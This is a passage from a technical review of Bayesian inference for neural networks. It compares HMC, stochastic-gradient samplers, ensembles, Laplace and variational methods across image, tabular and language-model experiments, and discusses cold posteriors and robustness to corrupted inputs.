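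Methods with similar accuracy could still make different predictions. Stochastic gradient HMC with cyclical steps was as accurate as HMC, but the two predicted different labels for about 7% of the images. Good calibration also did not imply closeness to the HMC reference. The ensemble and variational inference were the best calibrated, but variational inference was further from HMC than every other method except the single network. HMC itself was underconfident.

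The HMC reference was not the best at detecting unfamiliar images either. When these were pictures of house numbers, HMC had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the ensemble and 0.99 for a specialised detector that does not sample from a posterior.

### Corrupted images

Izmailov and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. HMC was the most accurate method on clean images but the least accurate on corrupted ones, slightly behind a single SGD network and about eight percentage points behind SGLD. Among the stochastic-gradient samplers, the one closest to HMC on clean images was less robust than plain SGLD. Ranking the methods by accuracy on corrupted images would therefore have favoured poorer approximations of the posterior.

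The earlier model with parameters a and b shows one way this can happen. Suppose it predicts a x₁ + b x₂, and both inputs equal 1 throughout training. The data determine a + b, but a − b keeps its prior variance of 2. If a corruption changes the inputs to 1.5 and 0.5 without changing the outcome, the prediction becomes (a + b) + ½(a − b), and its posterior variance rises from 0.01 to 0.51. Training with weight decay gives a = b, so the trained network's prediction does not change. The posterior's deviations cancel on average in this linear model, but they may not after passing through a classifier's nonlinear layers.

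The posterior correctly describes what the data leave uncertain, since nothing in training determined a − b. But its predictions on new inputs are good only if the prior is sensible in the directions that those inputs make relevant.

### Doubts about the reference

A finite run cannot prove that a sampler has covered the whole posterior. Izmailov and colleagues checked their chains with a standard diagnostic, which compares the variance of the pooled samples with the average variance within a chain. Values near 1 suggest that the chains cover the same region. For the predicted probabilities, 91% of the values on CIFAR-10 and 98% on a dataset of film reviews were below 1.1. For some weights the values were very large, so the chains were in different parts of parameter space. Some of this difference is harmless, because swapping hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions.

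Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), however, argue in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* that even the best available inference, with impractical amounts of computation, does not represent the posterior faithfully. The HMC figures in the table give this some support. One chain disagreed with the other two on 6% of clean images and 14% of corrupted ones, and its total variation of 0.074 is not far below the 0.099 of the best sampler that needs less computation. Some of this difference may come from the limited number of samples. The HMC reference is accurate enough to separate a single network from an ensemble, but hardly enough to rank methods whose total variations differ by 0.005.

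Sharma and colleagues also questioned whether a distribution over all the weights is necessary. Across eight datasets and four kinds of inference, networks with a distribution over only some weights predicted as well as fully Bayesian ones, and sometimes better. In one small network, HMC on the first hidden layer alone represented uncertainty as well as HMC on all layers and ran about seven times faster.

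### Cold posteriors

A year before the HMC study, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues reported in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) that the posterior itself predicted badly. They sampled at a range of temperatures T, using minibatch gradients with momentum and friction. At T = 1, which corresponds to the posterior, a 20-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 did worse than a single network trained with SGD. Accuracy and log predictive density improved markedly at temperatures below 0.1, and even T = 0.0001 beat both T = 1 and SGD. For a network that classified film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

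This is awkward for Bayesian inference because using a low temperature amounts to counting the same evidence several times. In the running example, T = 0.1 has the same effect as having 1,000 observations instead of 100. Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers had used low temperatures, a few of them by accident, and knew of no published Bayesian network that performed well at T = 1.

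Later work offered several explanations:

- **Data augmentation.** Image classifiers usually train on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image. The copies add information, but the formula for the posterior still counts each image once, so a lower temperature partly corrects the count. When Izmailov and colleagues reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues without augmentation, the effect disappeared.
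- **The likelihood.** Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of the effect to augmentation and to the likelihood used for classification. The running example shows how a likelihood can have this effect. If the observations have variance 0.25 but the model assumes 1, then T = 0.25 gives exactly the posterior of the correct model. If image labels are cleaner than a classifier's likelihood allows for, lowering the temperature would help in the same way.
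- **The prior.** Wenzel and colleagues suspected that Gaussian priors on the weights were inadequate. The evidence for this is weaker. Izmailov and colleagues varied the prior's width and still did better than SGD at every setting. On film reviews, three differently shaped priors gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%.

Augmentation explains the image results better than the film-review results, since cropping and flipping apply only to images. On the reviews, Izmailov and colleagues used HMC with a prior variance of 1/40 and found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log predictive density of the temperatures they tried. The sampler or the prior may explain the difference from the earlier result.

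Low temperatures can still help when the inputs change. Izmailov and colleagues found that cooling made HMC considerably more robust to noisy images. This fits the a + b example, where cooling shrinks all the spread, including the spread in a − b that comes from the prior. But better prediction at T = 0.1 doesn't show how well a method approximates the posterior at T = 1.

### Large ensembles with and without local spread

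In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding a local Gaussian around each member improves a deep ensemble. They used two image datasets, a sentiment dataset and a molecular dataset, and trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture. From these they formed ensembles of up to 20 networks and added local spread with SWAG, a last-layer Laplace approximation, or a more flexible version of that approximation.

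The table gives each method's average rank on log predictive density, where 1 is best and 5 is worst. Weight averaging uses the mean of the SWAG iterates without their spread.

| Method | 1 network | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain networks | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Weight averaging | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
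| Flexible Laplace | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

With a single network, every form of local spread helped. With ten or more networks, the plain ensemble ranked first. At 20 networks it matched or beat nearly all the ensembles with local spread, with small exceptions on the molecular data. In several cases weight averaging also beat SWAG, which samples around the same averaged weights, so in those cases the added spread made the results worse.

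On unfamiliar data, the ensembles with local spread instead did slightly better. Jordahn and colleagues found that this gain often came with worse predictions on familiar data. This is plausible for any method that widens all predictions, since the extra width helps where the network has learned little but makes its other predictions worse.

### Samplers that start from trained networks

Local Gaussians are crude, and a sampler might describe each basin better. Sommer and Rügamer argue in their position paper that sampling now takes about as long as the initial optimisation, where it used to take ten or a hundred times as long. The saving depends on warm starts, which means that each chain begins at an already trained network. They summarise results for four larger models:

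| Model | Parameters sampled | Measure | Optimised baseline | Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Log predictive density (higher is better) | −0.30 (ensemble) | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Log predictive density | −0.99 (ensemble) | −0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Test loss (lower is better) | 0.56 (weight averaging) | 0.31 |
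| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 218 million of 8 billion | AUROC for unfamiliar inputs | 0.80 (SGD) | 0.95 |

Calibration error also fell for the wide convolutional network, from 0.014 to 0.005. Accuracy changed much less than the probabilities did, rising from 90% to 91% for ResNet-18 and staying at 77% for the vision transformer.

The ResNet-18 and transformer results come from Sommer and colleagues' microcanonical sampler. For ResNet-18, they ran eight chains after the initial training, each with 15,000 minibatch steps, or roughly 150 passes through the data. The HMC study used about 50,000 times as many passes for its smaller network. The eight chains gave 800 networks to average, while the competing ensemble had eight, so each prediction required a hundred times as much computation. Sommer and Rügamer name compressing such samples into a form that is quicker to use as one of the field's two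 main open problems.

The choice of sampler mattered less than the step size. On ResNet-18, SGLD with cyclical steps scored −0.258 and the microcanonical sampler −0.260. On the vision transformer, SGLD with cyclical steps and stochastic gradient HMC had better log predictive densities than the ensemble but slightly lower accuracy. The microcanonical sampler's score on the transformer fell from −0.77 at a step size of 0.15 to −1.06 at 0.20, worse than the ensemble without sampling.

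On ResNet-18, a single chain of the microcanonical sampler scored −0.35, which was better than one trained network (−0.44) but worse than the ensemble of eight (−0.30). Sommer and colleagues also tested local approximations around a single network. The Laplace approximation scored −0.45 and IVON, the variational method, scored −1.62. They ran IVON with its default settings, and a score so far below that of an ordinary network suggests that these settings did not suit the task.

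Sampling did better against ensembles on a small regression problem. Sommer and Rügamer report that one chain of 1,000 samples matched 35 separately trained networks in less time, but these networks had only three hidden layers of 16 units.

None of these comparisons measures the distance to the posterior. Sommer and colleagues acknowledge that, for a neural network, a high log predictive density does not imply a faithful approximation of the posterior. As with ensembles, the number of warm-started chains in each basin depends on the optimiser. The sampled networks predict better than the plain ensembles, which is useful even if the samples do not follow the posterior.

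### Thirty tabular datasets

In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (October 2026), Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues found much smaller gains from sampling. They studied networks that take a whole training dataset as input and predict new cases without further training. Such a network learns from a very large number of synthetic datasets, each drawn from a prior over possible tasks. Its average loss over these datasets is lowest when it outputs the posterior predictive distribution under that prior.

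In this setting, ordinary optimisation can therefore produce Bayesian predictions from a single network. Suppose a network is trained on many sets of 100 observations, each set with its own mean drawn from a standard Gaussian. Its best prediction for a new observation would have a variance of about 1.01, the same as the posterior's prediction. Hülskamp and colleagues checked this on synthetic classification tasks where they could run 24 sampling chains each. The chains predicted only slightly better than the network.

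The network's weights are still uncertain, because separate training runs give slightly different predictors. Hülskamp and colleagues tested three ways of averaging over the weights on 30 real classification datasets, using networks with 1.5 to 9 million parameters. The table shows the percentage improvement in log predictive density for networks given up to 1,000 rows of data.

| Network size | Ensemble, over its average member | IVON with 64 samples, over its mean | Sampling, over the ensemble |
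|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 3.10 | 2.48 | 0.27 |
| Small | 2.89 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Medium | 2.67 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Large | 1.69 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The ensembles had eight members, or four for the large network. Averaging probabilities can never lower the log predictive density below the members' average, so only the size of the ensembles' gain over their average member is informative. Warm-started microcanonical chains added at most 0.42%, with 10,000 rows, and adaptive stochastic gradient HMC gave no reliable gain despite an extensive search over its settings. IVON's gain disappeared with 10,000 rows, which is more than the networks were trained on.

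Hülskamp and colleagues recommend plain ensembles for these models. Sommer and Rügamer are among the co-authors, so the contrast with the position paper does not come from rival groups favouring their own methods.

On ResNet-18 and the vision transformer, sampling improved the ensemble's log predictive density by about 14% and 22%, many times the gain on tabular data. Two differences may explain much of the gap. The image classifiers were trained on a limited number of images, about 13,000 in all for the transformer's dataset, whereas the tabular networks could be trained on as much synthetic data as needed, and more data should leave less uncertainty within a basin. Hülskamp and colleagues also sampled a tempered posterior, whose width depends on an effective sample size they chose, so a different choice might change the gain.

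Ensemble size may also explain why sampling helped the image classifiers while local Gaussians hurt the largest ensembles of Jordahn and colleagues. SWAG ranked ahead of plain networks in ensembles of five but behind them in ensembles of ten. The sampling experiments used eight chains for ResNet-18 and four for the transformer, near or below the size at which SWAG fell behind. Comparing 20 warm-started chains with 20 plain networks would show whether sampling still helps in larger ensembles.

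### Language models

Sommer and colleagues also sampled a small language model with 10.8 million parameters, which predicts a modernised Shakespeare text one character at a time. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per character. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely characters. With stochastic gradient HMC at its best step size, the results were:

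| | One starting network | Four starting networks |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised only | 5.07 | 4.45 |
| With sampling from each start | 4.72 | 4.26 |

Training four networks instead of one lowered the loss by 0.13 per character. Sampling around a single network lowered it by 0.07, and doing both lowered it by 0.17, which is less than the sum of the separate gains. The gains therefore overlap, but only partly, which is consistent with ensembles mainly covering differences between basins and samplers mainly covering the spread within each.

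Sampling can also make a good model much worse. With a step size ten times larger, stochastic gradient HMC raised the perplexity of the four-network average to 10.9. The microcanonical sampler, which adjusts its step size during the run, had a perplexity of 4.45, slightly better than its unsampled ensemble.

The fine-tuned Llama 3 in Sommer and Rügamer's summary is closer to the models people use. Stochastic gradient HMC raised its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs from 0.80 to 0.95, but also raised its loss on English text from 4.20 to 4.40, a perplexity increase of about 22%. Jordahn and colleagues had found the same trade-off in much smaller networks, with better results on unfamiliar data and worse results on familiar data. The Llama experiment sampled less than 3% of the model's weights, so it provides little information about the uncertainty in the rest.
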